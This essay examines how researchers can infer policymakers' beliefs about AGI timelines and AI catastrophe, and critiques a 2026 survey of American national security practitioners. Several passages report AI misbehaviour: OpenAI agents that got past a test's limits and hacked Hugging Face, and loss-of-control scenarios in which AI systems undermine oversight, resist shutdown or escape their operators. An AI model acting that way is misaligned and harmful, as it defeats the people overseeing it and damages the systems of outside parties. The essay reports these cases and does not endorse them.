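# What policymakers believe about when AGI will arrive and whether AI could cause catastrophe: the evidence

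## The claims, the people and the kinds of evidence

Governments make decisions about advanced artificial intelligence (AI) without knowing when, if ever, it will match people across nearly all intellectual work, or whether it could kill very large numbers of people or escape human control. The legislators, ministers, military officers and diplomats responsible hold beliefs on both questions that range from firm to barely formed. Few have stated their beliefs as a date or a probability, so researchers have to infer them from surveys, hearings, speeches, signatures, memoirs and budgets.

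Policymakers' beliefs matter because people act on a situation as they see it. In *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976), the political scientist Robert Jervis argued that many conflicts come from how leaders read their surroundings and one another's intentions, and that clashes of interest or imbalances of power cannot fully explain them. For example, leaders will harden their own posture if they see a rival's arms build-up as aggression, but may hold back if they think the rival is afraid. *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) extended the argument to AI in reporting a survey of 111 American national security practitioners for the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank.

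Policymakers have less evidence to go on with AI than with arms build-ups, where satellites can count tanks. In *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific review that governments commissioned after a 2023 summit, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) told policymakers to prepare for a loss of control over AI, though its likelihood, nature and timing all remain uncertain. When the evidence settles so little, officials' decisions depend more on their prior estimates, although party loyalty, alliances and money also shape what governments do.

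### A minister's sentence

On 17 December 2025 Baroness Lloyd of Effra, a junior minister in the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, replied in writing to a question about the risks of superintelligent AI. She acknowledged "considerable debate and uncertainty" about human-level and superhuman AI but said that "the possibility of their development must be taken seriously." Parallel Parliament, a website that republishes parliamentary records, includes the reply on its page *Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

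Lloyd gave no date or probability, so her wording does not favour one reading over another. Someone who expects human-level AI by 2030 can read the sentence as agreement. Someone who puts the chance at one in fifty can also endorse it, since even a small chance of something enormous deserves serious attention. So could a minister who had never considered the matter and had signed what civil servants put forward. Her examples do not help much either. She named two concerns of the AI Security Institute, the government body that studies the risks of advanced models: help for users who want to make chemical or biological weapons, and loss of control over autonomous systems. A person can worry about the weapons without expecting human-level AI.

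### What the terms mean

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches humans across nearly all intellectual tasks. Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is AI that greatly exceeds humans in nearly all domains. Small differences in wording change how capable a system must be to qualify. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues told their respondents that "AGI-like" systems have human-level knowledge and intelligence in all domains, which is stricter than "nearly all". A system that outperformed most mathematicians but mishandled a long office project would not meet their definition.

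US Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535* (2025), part of the annual defence authorisation act that became law the day after Lloyd's answer, requires the Pentagon to set up a committee to plan for systems that "approach or achieve artificial general intelligence". The committee's members include the Deputy Secretary of Defense and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The section defines "artificial intelligence" and "innovation ecosystem" but not AGI, so it gives them no test for deciding whether AGI has arrived.

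A timeline is a person's estimate of when AGI or ASI will arrive, stated as a date or as a probability by a date. A single date doesn't show how likely the person thinks an earlier or later arrival is. Suppose two officials both give 2035 as their best guess, but one sees a 10 percent chance of AGI by 2028 and the other sees a 10 percent chance by 2033. The first has much more reason to prepare now, yet their answers would be identical in a survey of best guesses alone. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues therefore asked each respondent for the years by which they saw a 10 percent, 50 percent and 90 percent chance of arrival.

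Politicians seldom talk this way. Lord Ranger of Northwood, a Conservative peer, told the House of Lords in February 2026 that most experts expect AGI between 2040 and 2045, "if at all" (Parallel Parliament, 2026). Ranger attributed this timeline to experts, and "if at all" could mean a 5 percent chance that AGI never arrives or a 60 percent chance.

Catastrophic risk is the chance of very large harm from AI, though the threshold for "very large" depends on the source. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues set it at more than 10 million deaths, or about one in 800 people now alive. Extinction risk is the chance that AI leads to the death of all humans. Extinction would also be a catastrophe, so nobody can consistently consider it more likely than catastrophe over the same period. But the survey's catastrophe question covered the period to 2050, while its extinction question covered the next 50 years,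 so a respondent who thought the danger was greatest after 2050 could consistently give extinction the higher probability.

"Loss of control" is the most troublesome term because its definitions differ. Broadly, it means that AI systems operate outside human control, and in the strict sense, that humans have no way to regain it. Bengio and colleagues use a version close to the strict sense, in which systems come to operate outside anyone's control "with no clear path to regaining control". The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), uses a broader definition. It covers risks from humans "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model" and does not require the loss to be permanent. A bill by the US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal is broader still.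 Its definition, reproduced in *Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025), includes an AI system that "deviates from rules established by human designers or operators".

In July 2026 several OpenAI agents got past the limits of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the science committee of the UK House of Commons, described the incident in *AI safety and ARIA governance* (House of Commons, 2026), a letter to the minister for AI. The agents' conduct was loss of control under the senators' wording, but under that of Bengio and colleagues it would qualify only if nobody had a clear way to get control back. Two officials could therefore agree on every fact of the case and give opposite answers when a pollster asked whether loss of control had already happened.

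The definitions differ on how control is lost as well as how much. Bengio and colleagues focus on "active" scenarios, in which AI systems undermine oversight, and distinguish them from "passive" ones, in which people rely on AI so heavily that they gradually lose control. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) uses "loss of control" for both. A legislator who fears the slow handover of decisions to machines and a general who fears a system that resists shutdown may both use the term but mean different things.

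Loss of control also does not imply extinction. Stix and colleagues sorted scenarios from the literature by severity and persistence, and reserved the label "strict" for events as severe and permanent as the end of humanity. That label merges loss of control with extinction-level harm, and the two are better kept apart. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) allows for irreversible cases that stop short of catastrophe, such as a future in which humanity survives but no longer matters much. The British government has not offered a definition. In February 2026, an MP asked the science department how it defined AI loss of control and whether other departments shared the definition. The reply, in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), described research programmes and said that "many experts" take the possibility seriously, but gave no definition.

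### Holding one belief without the others

Beliefs about when AGI will arrive and whether AI could cause catastrophe are only loosely connected, as two invented officials illustrate. The first thinks AGI is 80 percent likely by 2030 and that, if it arrives, the chance of human extinction is 0.1 percent. Together, these estimates imply a 0.08 percent risk of extinction from AGI that arrives by 2030. This official wants the civil service reorganised quickly and regards talk of extinction as a distraction. The second official thinks AGI has a 2 percent chance of arriving by 2050, if the idea makes sense at all, but sees a 10 percent chance that someone will use ordinary AI tools to build a pathogen that kills more than 10 million people before then. This official wants strict checks on companies that sell synthetic DNA.

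Only the first official would appear to take advanced AI seriously in a survey about AGI alone, and only the second would in a survey about catastrophe alone. Neither would sign a petition against superintelligence, but their reasons would be unrelated.

Real respondents split in similar ways. In the think tank's survey, the median best guess for AGI's arrival was 2032, yet most respondents put the chance of extinction below 1 percent and ranked hostile use of AI as the leading threat to the United States. One respondent denied that AGI and ASI were "useful constructs to inform policy".

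Other people do hold both beliefs, but the numbers they give still need careful reading. Opening a Lords debate in January 2026, Lord Fairfax warned of extinction from superintelligence and feared a window of "only, say, five years" (Parallel Parliament, 2026). He was referring to the time left to protect people, so it would be wrong to record this as a forecast that ASI will arrive in 2031.

### Belief, attention, statement and position

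A person's belief is the estimate they would give if they had to bet on it. It is different from salience, political scientists' term for how much attention the person gives the matter. A minister may privately put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 20 percent but spend only ten minutes a year on it, because voters write to them about hospital waiting lists. A legislator may talk about AI every week because a data centre is being built in their constituency, yet have no view on AGI.

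What people say is separate from what they believe, and it changes with the occasion. On 26 January 2026, nearly six weeks after her written answer, Lloyd told the Lords that superintelligence was the subject of debate "regarding its definition and whether it is achievable" (Parallel Parliament, 2026). This sounds less concerned than her earlier "must be taken seriously", though in the same reply she promised vigilance and preparation for rapid advances. She may have changed her mind between the two answers, but a different question and a different brief would explain the change just as well.

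Another kind of evidence is the official position of the institution a person works for. Kanishka Narayan, then another junior minister in the department and now the minister for AI, had used the December sentence about AGI and ASI word for word in an answer on 3 December, which is also on Parallel Parliament. The identical wording shows that the sentence is the department's. It is good evidence of what the department was willing to put on record, but very weak evidence of what Lloyd or Narayan thinks.

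Institutions focus on different risks for reasons that may have nothing to do with what their staff believe. According to *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), the Korea AI Safety Institute has loss of control within its mandate, while its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, works mainly on cybersecurity and on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. An analyst at the American centre may still worry more about loss of control than anyone at the Korean institute, and the two mandates would not show it.

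### The people and the evidence

A policymaker is a legislator, minister, serving official, military officer, diplomat or senior staff member who shapes government decisions. Members of the House of Lords are unelected but count as legislators because they debate and amend bills. AI executives, academics and campaigners do not count, even if they influence policymakers. Former officials are a borderline case. They can speak more freely than their successors but know less about current thinking, so their accounts are most useful as evidence about the years when they held office. Published samples often mix these groups. In the think tank's survey, 87 percent of respondents were current or former members of the US government, and the other 13 percent had never served in it.

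Eight kinds of evidence bear on what such people believe.

| Kind of evidence | What it can show | What it bears on most directly |
|---|---|---|
| Surveys | Estimates, sometimes with numbers, from people who agreed to answer | Belief |
| Hearings and debates | What named members ask and assert on the record | Statement |
| Text counts | How often legislators mention AGI or extinction, and whether that is changing | Attention |
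| Committee reports | Wording that members of several parties could accept | Institutional position |
| Signatures | Who will put their name to a claim that someone else drafted | Statement |
| Leaders' speeches | What a head of government wants an audience to hear | Statement |
| Officials' accounts | What colleagues said in private, as one participant remembers it | Belief, at second hand |
| Budgets and laws | What a government will pay for or require | Institutional position |

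Surveys are the only source in which policymakers are asked directly what they believe, and they are offered anonymity to encourage frank answers. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues kept every response confidential and published aggregate figures and unattributed quotations, so nobody can compare a particular general's or diplomat's estimate with that person's speeches or decisions. The public record on named policymakers consists mostly of what they chose to say to an audience.

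## How what officials say can differ from what they believe

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just resigned from the AI company Anthropic, wrote on X that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Three days later, Solender (2026) reported in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* that dozens of members of Congress had since called for urgent action. Some may have feared this for years and finally felt safe to say so. Others may have wanted to look responsive two months before an election, and others may have had no view until a reporter asked for one. Members in all three groups would have posted much the same thing. Economists and political scientists have studied these possibilities separately, as preference falsification, cheap talk and non-attitudes.

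### Cheap talk and costly signals

Cheap talk is a statement that has little direct consequence for the speaker, whether or not it is sincere. *Cheap Talk, Coordination, and Entry* (Farrell, 1987) used the term for messages between firms that were costless, nonbinding and nonverifiable. A legislator's post about extinction fits that description because it takes a minute to write, doesn't commit the legislator to a vote, and can't be checked against what the legislator thinks.

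Such talk can still carry information. Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, argued that it is sometimes credible but does not generally work well. Much depends on whether speaker and listener want the same thing. Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 4* of an MIT game theory course, gave the extreme case, in which a speaker who wants the same response whatever the truth is can convey nothing. A member of Congress who wants to appear concerned to anxious voters is in that position. The same member has reason to be frank with a colleague who will work with them on a bill, because a misleading estimate would waste both their time.

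A statement is more credible when making it, or going back on it, would harm the speaker. In *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, Fearon (1997) described two ways leaders can make their intentions believable to other states. They can sink costs, for example by mobilising troops, which is expensive whatever happens next. Or they can tie their hands by making a commitment that their own public will punish them for abandoning. A minister who resigned over superintelligence policy would sink a cost, and one who promised a bill by spring would tie their hands. In *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, Quek tested these two methods and two others in experiments, and found that each can improve credibility when the costs are high.

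Coxon gave up equity in Anthropic by leaving after four months. That is good evidence that Coxon believed the warning, though not that the warning is right. The members of Congress who repeated the warning gave up nothing, so Coxon's departure is no evidence of whether they believe it.

The beliefs of Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, are harder to infer. Fox Business' *China winning AI race would be 'catastrophic,' says Ted Cruz* reports that he had earlier called losing the AI race to China "catastrophic". After Coxon's post, he went on *The View* and pointed to legislation on AI's "catastrophic risks", according to BNN Bloomberg's *More U.S. lawmakers seek new AI rules* (2026). House Republican leaders had shown no sign of treating the matter as pressing, so a Republican probably risked more by speaking than a Democrat did, but mentioning a bill on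 a talk show still carries little risk. Cruz may have changed his mind, held both worries all along, or simply needed an answer.

### Beliefs people hide

The economist Timur Kuran studied the opposite problem in *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995). Econlib's *The Prevalence of Preference Falsification* quotes his definitions. A private preference is what a person would express without social pressure, and a public preference is what the person conveys to others. Preference falsification is choosing a public preference that differs from the private one. Kuran wrote about what people want, but social pressure can also make them hide what they think is true.

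The philosopher Loren Lomasky notes that one of Kuran's cases is the abrupt collapse of Communist regimes in Eastern Europe. When most opponents of a regime stay quiet, each underestimates how many others there are. Once a few speak, speaking becomes safer for the rest, and public opinion can seem to shift in weeks although private opinion has hardly changed.

Officials who feared AI had a reason to stay quiet. In 2023 the White House press secretary, Karine Jean-Pierre, laughed at a question about whether it was "crazy" to worry that AI would kill everyone on Earth (Krueger, 2023, *Facing ai extinction*). British staffers and MPs told the campaign group ControlAI that nobody would sign a statement containing the word "extinction", but more than 100 UK parliamentarians had backed one by February 2026, according to *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, by García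 Martínez, who gave the briefings for ControlAI. García Martínez found the earliest supporters the hardest to win because they saw more risk in taking a stance. After 40 or 50 supporters, each new one took less effort.

Kuran's theory would predict this pattern if many parliamentarians had been hiding a fear. But the pattern would look the same if they had no such fear and joined once it was safe, especially as more constituents were writing to them about AI. A list of names cannot separate these two explanations, but an anonymous survey taken before the first names appeared could have helped.

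Private conversations seem to reveal beliefs that officials don't state in public. In *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), MIRI's Nate Soares described a dinner with an elected official. Another guest cautiously suggested that AI might help Iran with nuclear material. The official replied that superintelligence wiping out humanity was a much bigger worry, and that the process could start in as little as three years. Soares also co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book arguing that superintelligence would kill everyone. He said that members of Congress had praised the book in private but that none would yet endorse it in public.

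Officials may also tailor what they say at a dinner to the other guests. Soares acknowledges that elected officials may just be telling supporters what they want to hear, and among people worried about AI, expressing alarm is the polite thing to do. But the official's reply went well beyond what the other guests had dared to say, which is some evidence that it was sincere. Soares appears to tell the same story in *Isn’t it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?*, so the two accounts should count as a single piece of testimony.

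Officials can also hide doubt out of politeness. García Martínez (2025), in *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, warned that parliamentarians will not say "I think this is stupid" to a visitor's face, and judged meetings by what members did afterwards. Any belief that officials conceal from campaigners may well be scepticism, whereas in front of the White House press in 2023 it was more likely to be fear.

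### Answers with no belief behind them

Some people have no view to conceal because they have never formed one. In *The nature of belief systems in mass publics* (1964), Converse used interviews in which the same Americans answered the same policy questions roughly two years apart. On a typical question, only about 13 in 20 people took the same side twice, compared with the 10 expected if everyone had answered at random. One possible explanation is that six people held firm views and the other 14 answered at random, with half of those 14 repeating their answer by chance.

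Converse tested this two-group model on a question about the roles of government and private business in areas such as housing and electricity, and it fitted almost perfectly. Across the questions in general, people's answers from four years earlier predicted their latest answers as well as those from two years earlier did. If people had been changing their minds gradually, the more recent answers should have predicted better. The biographical page *Philip Converse* traces the name "non-attitudes" for these unstable views to a 1970 essay.

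Converse expected politicians to hold much more stable views. There were no repeated interviews with them, but answers to the survey's questions matched congressional votes closely enough for Converse to deduce that about 18 in 20 congressmen would take the same side two years later.

That figure may not carry over to AGI. Converse asked about jobs, schools and foreign aid, which the parties had fought over for years. Candidates for Congress had learned which opinions went together. The average association between their views on different domestic issues was 0.53, compared with 0.23 among the public, on a scale where 0 means no association. Views on superintelligence don't belong to any such set of opinions. García Martínez found that 80 to 85 percent of the parliamentarians were only somewhat familiar with AI, mostly from occasional use of chatbots, and later reported that a member's party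 was a poor predictor of how a meeting would go. Even an MP who has held the same view on housing for 20 years could make up an opinion about AGI when asked.

Anonymous surveys can draw out beliefs that legislators hide, but they don't help when a legislator has no belief about the subject. Unprompted interest is a better sign of a real belief. Converse found that people who had raised a subject themselves gave much steadier answers about it. A legislator who has brought up loss of control for years without prompting is therefore more likely to have a real belief about it than one who first mentioned it in September 2026.

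### How much a statement is worth

A statement supports a belief only as far as believers are likelier than non-believers to make it. This follows from Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence. In terms of odds:

odds of belief after the statement = odds before × (share of believers who would say it ÷ share of non-believers who would say it)

Suppose 20 of 100 officials believe that AI could end humanity, and the other 80 either reject the idea or have no view. Suppose also that 30 percent of the believers would say publicly that AI could end humanity, as would 10 percent of the others. Six believers and eight non-believers would then say it, so 43 percent of the officials who say it would believe it. Of the 86 who stay silent, 14, or 16 percent, would believe it. Hearing an official make the statement triples the odds that the official believes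 it, from 1:4 to 3:4, because believers are three times as likely to make it.

The table changes only how willing people are to speak. All the figures are invented.

| Situation | Believers who say it | Non-believers who say it | Chance that a speaker believes it | Chance that a silent official believes it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 30% | 10% | 43% | 16% |
| Saying it is fashionable | 60% | 40% | 27% | 14% |
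| Saying it is costly | 10% | 1% | 71% | 19% |

When alarm becomes fashionable, the number of speakers rises from 14 to 44 although nobody has changed their mind, so counting names would wrongly suggest that many had. Each statement becomes weaker evidence of belief, while silence becomes slightly stronger evidence of disbelief. When voicing alarm is risky, fewer than three officials in 100 speak, but those who do probably mean it. The others' silence is then almost no evidence of what they believe, so a small number of public warnings from officials in 2023 would not have meant that few were worried.

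Political risk makes speaking out better evidence of belief only if it deters non-believers more than believers. If it cut the share who speak out from 30 to 3 percent among believers and from 10 to 1 percent among non-believers, the chance that a speaker is a believer would still be 43 percent. American politics gives non-believers reasons both to stay quiet and to speak out. García Martínez wrote that Silicon Valley companies and investors were putting up to $200 million into super PACs, US campaign groups that can spend without limit, to unseat politicians they considered too unsupportive of AI development. A politician who isn't worried about AI has little reason to risk becoming a target. But Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) noted that Americans were already souring on AI over jobs, power bills and data centres, and in a district where voters feel this way, a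 non-believer could gain votes by sounding alarmed.

Doubts about a view are also harder to express publicly when that view is fashionable. In the week of Coxon's post, the senior Democrat on one congressional committee told Solender "I think he's wrong", but only on condition of anonymity.

The result also depends on the share of officials who believed to begin with, which nobody knows. If that share were only 5 percent, the chance that a speaker in the starting case believed would be 14 percent rather than 43 percent. A second post by the same legislator adds little evidence, since whatever prompted the first probably prompted the second.

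### Speaking for an office

Officials often say things because their job requires it. If a minister would read out a cleared line whatever they believed, hearing them say it is not evidence that they believe it. Someone who thought there was a 20 percent chance that the minister believed it should still think so afterwards. The sentence that Lloyd and Narayan both gave Parliament is an example of such a line.

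Peter Kyle, then Britain's science secretary, said at the Munich Security Conference in 2025 that losing control of advanced AI, and of AGI in particular, "would be catastrophic" (quoted in García Martínez). He did not say how likely that was. If any science secretary would have given the same speech, it shows the government's position but not Kyle's own estimate.

Diplomats have even less freedom to say what they believe. A diplomat who privately expects AGI by 2030 will still ask to remove a paragraph on superintelligence from a draft text if their government tells them to.

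Legislators can speak more freely, but staff may write their questions, and asking about a risk doesn't show that a legislator believes in it. At a House roundtable in April 2026, Eli Crane, an Arizona Republican, asked whether anyone on the panel believed that "we might be simultaneously engineering our own destruction", according to the Office of Rep. Dave Min's *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026). Crane could have asked because he feared this or because he hoped an expert would dismiss the idea. One panellist did dismiss it, replying, "I don't think it's going to kill us".

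Departures from the script are better evidence of what ministers believe. Suppose 10 percent of ministers who believe AI could end humanity would add a warning of their own to the cleared line, but only 2 percent of the others would. The probability that a minister who added a warning holds that belief would then be 56 percent, up from 20 percent.

### Whether private belief matters

One could object that the difference between what officials say and what they believe doesn't matter, because only public positions are binding. A vote counts the same whether a member casts it out of conviction or to follow fashion, and a leader who has made a public commitment will find it hard to back down, whatever they privately think. The anonymous Democrat who thought Coxon was wrong still supported a select committee on AI, on the grounds that it would save staff from having to learn the subject. If the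 House sets up the committee, it will have the same powers whatever that member's reasons were.

The objection works for decisions that a law or a promise already covers, but it is weaker in a crisis, when officials have to act before anyone has agreed a position. Suppose two officials who have made identical public statements get the same report overnight that an AI system may be escaping its operators' control. The signs in the report are five times as likely if the escape is real as if it is a false alarm. An official who had put the chance of such an escape at 1 percent should now put it at about 5 percent and might reasonably wait until morning, while one who had put it at 20 percent should now put it at about 56 percent and might order a shutdown.

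This argument assumes that officials would act on their private estimates, and the evidence for that is limited. Converse saw a fit between survey answers and congressional votes, which is some support, but these were routine votes on familiar issues, where party could explain both the answer and the vote. Kuran describes how hidden views suddenly came to matter in Eastern Europe, but these were mostly ordinary citizens' views about what they wanted. Jervis's argument that leaders act on how they perceive a rival is more relevant, but he was writing about conflict between states. None of the three tested whether an official's private estimate of a danger predicts what that official does when the danger later seems to arrive.

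## The 2026 survey of American national security practitioners

Between 30 April and 15 July 2026, the Institute for Security and Technology collected 111 completed questionnaires from people in and around American national security. The survey asked for years and probabilities as well as opinions. It was confidential, so officials who would never give a date for AGI in a hearing may have been willing to give one. In *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence*, Mauro (2026) quotes Bridget Williams of the Forecasting Research Institute, which helped develop and analyse the survey, as saying that this group had been "very difficult to reach in the past". Several versions of the results have since circulated, and some are wrong.

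### How the institute found its respondents

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on the risks of advanced AI, supported the survey. The institute also hosts a public statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely. The project drew inspiration from the physicist Arthur Compton, who in 1942 had to estimate the probability that the first atomic bomb would ignite the atmosphere. The two institutes announced the project in the Institute for Security and Technology's *IST launches the AI Risk Barometer project* (2025), where Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute said that governance should draw on the views of national security professionals "if we are to align policy with the scale of the risks ahead".

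None of this shows that the funder influenced the answers, and Tkeshelashvili and colleagues take sole responsibility for the analysis. But this could have affected who took part. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Risk Barometer* page opens with the claim that AI "is advancing faster than our ability to govern it". An invitee who looked up the project and found that claim alarmist had less reason to spend 30 to 50 minutes answering more than 70 questions for a $150 honorarium.

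The institute aimed for 100 responses. It sent 350 invitations through its professional networks and asked participants to suggest others (snowball sampling). Most people filled in the form online, but 16 answered in an interview, where they may have felt some pressure to sound thoughtful or responsible. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues doubt that this changed the overall results.

They also acknowledge that this was a convenience sample of people the institute could reach, and that it probably contains too many people who already see AI as an important issue. The foreword, by the institute's chief executive Philip Reiner and the retired general Jack Shanahan, is less careful. It describes the sample size as "designed to ensure our audience was not overly biased in either direction", but a larger sample reduces only the error that comes from chance. If the institute's contacts worry about AI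 more than their colleagues do, surveying a thousand of them would give the same skewed picture as surveying a hundred.

### Who answered

About 97 of the 111 respondents work or have worked for the US government. Half of them had served for at least ten years, nearly a quarter for 20 or more, and one for 42. They included former under secretaries, retired generals and former senior directors on the National Security Council staff. Among those with government service, 47 percent had worked in the Department of Defense, 36 percent in the State Department, 33 percent in the Executive Office of the President and 21 percent in the intelligence agencies. Seventeen percent had worked in or for Congress, 13 percent in the Department of Energy, 9 percent in the Department of Commerce, 6 percent in the FBI and 14 percent elsewhere. The shares add up to nearly 200 percent because many had worked in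 more than one place.

These percentages exclude the roughly 14 respondents who had never been in government. The summary line of Nextgov's *Dozens of current, former officials see at least a 10% chance* (DiMolfetta, 2026) therefore overstates the share with Defense Department service as "nearly half of respondents". The correct figure is about 45 people, or 41 percent of the sample. By the same calculation, only about 16 respondents had any experience in Congress, including its staff and support agencies, so the survey is weak evidence about legislators.

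Most respondents were also AI specialists of some kind. More than 93 percent had engaged with AI policy, risk or strategy, and 85 percent dealt with AI's risks and opportunities in their jobs. National security practitioners whose work is far from AI, such as a colonel who runs a supply depot, probably weren't invited.

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues do not break down the answers by agency or by whether a respondent still serves, even in the appendices on additional results and the survey's limitations. They also do not publish how many respondents were still in government, though Williams said at the launch that there were many. So nobody outside the project can tell whether the timelines come mostly from current decision-makers or from people who left government years ago and joined think tanks. There may be a good reason for leaving some of this out. Only about six respondents had served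 in the FBI, and publishing their answers separately would reveal little about the bureau and might help a colleague identify them. A comparison of current and former officials would be much less likely to identify anyone.

### The dates and what they mean

The survey defines AGI-like systems as matching humans in all domains, and ASI-like systems as having knowledge and intelligence "significantly surpassing humans in all domains". Autonomy is separate from both definitions, so a system that could answer any question as well as a person but acted only when asked could count as AGI-like.

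For each milestone, respondents gave three years as their 10th, 50th and 90th percentile forecasts. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues give the example of someone who answers 2028, 2032 and 2050 for AGI. That person sees an even chance that AGI arrives by 2032 and a 10 percent chance that it arrives after 2050 or never.

The median best guess for the arrival of AGI was 2032. Sixty-three percent of respondents gave a best guess of 2032 or earlier, and 80 percent gave 2035 or earlier. These percentages are shares of respondents, not probabilities, so someone whose best guess is 2035 counts toward the 80 percent but still sees an even chance that AGI will come later. According to Tkeshelashvili and colleagues' web summary, the median respondent was 90 percent confident of AGI by 2040. This figure appears to be the median of respondents' 90th percentile years, so it may not come from the same person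 as the 2032 median.

Two respondents gave their three years in reverse order, and the analysts switched them round. Another 17 gave years that were out of order in both directions, such as a 10 percent year later than the 50 percent year. The analysts dropped these people's early and late years but kept their best guesses. That was reasonable, though someone who misread the question may have got the best guess wrong too. Because these problems affected about one respondent in six, the early and late dates are less reliable than the 2032 median.

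The median date for the move from AGI to ASI was 2038, six years after the median date for AGI, 2032. The median gap between the two was five years, because the median of the individual gaps need not equal the gap between the medians. For example, if three people expect AGI in 2030, 2032 and 2040, and ASI in 2035, 2038 and 2043, the median dates are six years apart. But the individual gaps are five, six and three years, so the median gap is five.

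Twenty respondents said the move to ASI would never happen. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues don't say whether the 2038 median includes them. If it excludes them, counting their answers as later than any date would probably make the median later. The answer "never" is also hard to interpret, because one person may think that machines cannot greatly exceed humans at everything, and another may reject the whole idea of ASI.

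The analysts also built a single pooled distribution of arrival dates. They fitted a curve to each respondent's three years, centred on the best guess and with a separate width on each side. The person who answered 2028, 2032 and 2050 would get a curve with a steep slope on the early side and a long tail on the late side. The analysts then picked a respondent at random and drew a year from that person's curve, drawing again if the year fell before 2026. They repeated this many times to produce the pooled distribution.

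The pooled distribution combines disagreement between people with each person's uncertainty, so it may not match what any one respondent believes. Its shape also depends on the curve the analysts used, which they call a split-normal. In a textbook split-normal, the wider side holds more of the probability. If the widths of the two sides matched the distances in the example, the curve would give about an 18 percent chance of AGI by 2032, although the respondent had said 50 percent. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues do not say whether they corrected for this, but they warn that the pooled result depends on their modelling assumptions and present it only as a complement to the raw answers.

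### Whether forecasters agree

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues write that these timelines "sit close to the professional forecasting community's predictions". They cite two sources for this, but neither is an exact match.

One is *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020), a question on Metaculus, a website where volunteers forecast events. It sets a much lower bar than human-level ability in all domains. One of its requirements involves the video game Montezuma's Revenge, as a trader pointed out on the page *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025* on Manifold, a prediction market. In August 2025 the Metaculus median for this weaker system was April 2027, more than five years before the practitioners' date for a far more capable one. The two forecasts could therefore be compatible, but they don't confirm each other.

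A harder Metaculus question would have supported the claim of agreement better than the one cited. In March 2026, *When will the first general AI system be devised* had an estimate of September 2032, almost the same as the practitioners' median. According to Manifold's question of the same name, which copies the criteria, a system must among other things pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test, in which judges exchange text, images and audio with it and try to tell it from a human. Even this test is easier to check than "all domains", and a system could pass it while falling short of the survey's definition.

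The other source they cite is a model from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that uses "AGI" for an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. "Top experts" sets a higher standard than the survey's "human-level", although "virtually all" is looser than "all". Many of the group's published dates are for a milestone short of AGI called the Automated Coder, which an AI company reaches when it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. Daniel Kokotajlo's median forecast for that milestone moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in the *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

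The group's forecasts also assume that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, with no government slowing it down. The practitioners' question had no such condition. A respondent who thought AGI was technically possible by 2030 but expected regulation or a war over Taiwan to delay it might have answered 2033. Two people's answers can therefore match or differ regardless of whether they agree about the technology.

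The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) would be a closer comparison, since it collected new AGI timelines from experts and experienced forecasters while the practitioners' survey was still open. But even a perfect match would be weak evidence that the date is right. People who work on AI policy read published forecasts, and some of them will have answered 2032 because forecasters did.

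### A probability that became a head count

Respondents also estimated the probability that AI will operate outside human control within ten years. The median was 33 percent, and 87 percent of respondents gave at least 10 percent. The middle half of the answers ran from 15 to 75 percent, with clusters towards both ends, so relatively few people may have given an answer near the median.

The web summary misreported this median probability of 33 percent, stating that "33% expected that scenario to occur within 10 years". The press release, the Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), repeated the sentence. A median probability is not the share of respondents who expect an event. If all 111 respondents had answered 33 percent, the median would be 33 percent, but none of them would think loss of control more likely than not. If 37 had been certain that it would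 happen and 74 certain that it wouldn't, a third would expect it, but the median would be zero.

Based on the published figures, between a quarter and a half of respondents thought loss of control was more likely than not. At least a quarter gave it a probability of 75 percent or more, and at least half gave it 33 percent or less. The share could be a third, but the institute hasn't published the exact figure.

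Mauro reports that Tkeshelashvili went further at the launch, saying respondents were "very confident" that AI would operate outside human control within ten years. But the median respondent thought it twice as likely that this would not happen as that it would. DiMolfetta's headline was more accurate than the institute's summary because it said only that dozens of officials saw at least a 10 percent chance.

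The wording of the scenario also differs between the web summary and the full report. The summary describes AI operating beyond human control "with no way to regain it", which is loss of control in the strict sense, but the full report omits those words when it gives the result. If respondents saw the strict version, many of their answers are hard to reconcile with their views on catastrophe. A respondent might see a 33 percent chance of losing control and a 4 percent chance of an AI catastrophe that kills more than 10 million people. Even if every such catastrophe came from a loss of control, this person would think that about seven in eight losses of control would not kill that many people. That view is coherent, especially for the 39 percent of respondents who ranked people gradually ceding agency to AI among their top three threats. But some may have imagined a milder event, such as an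 agent that breaks its limits and is brought back under control the same day.

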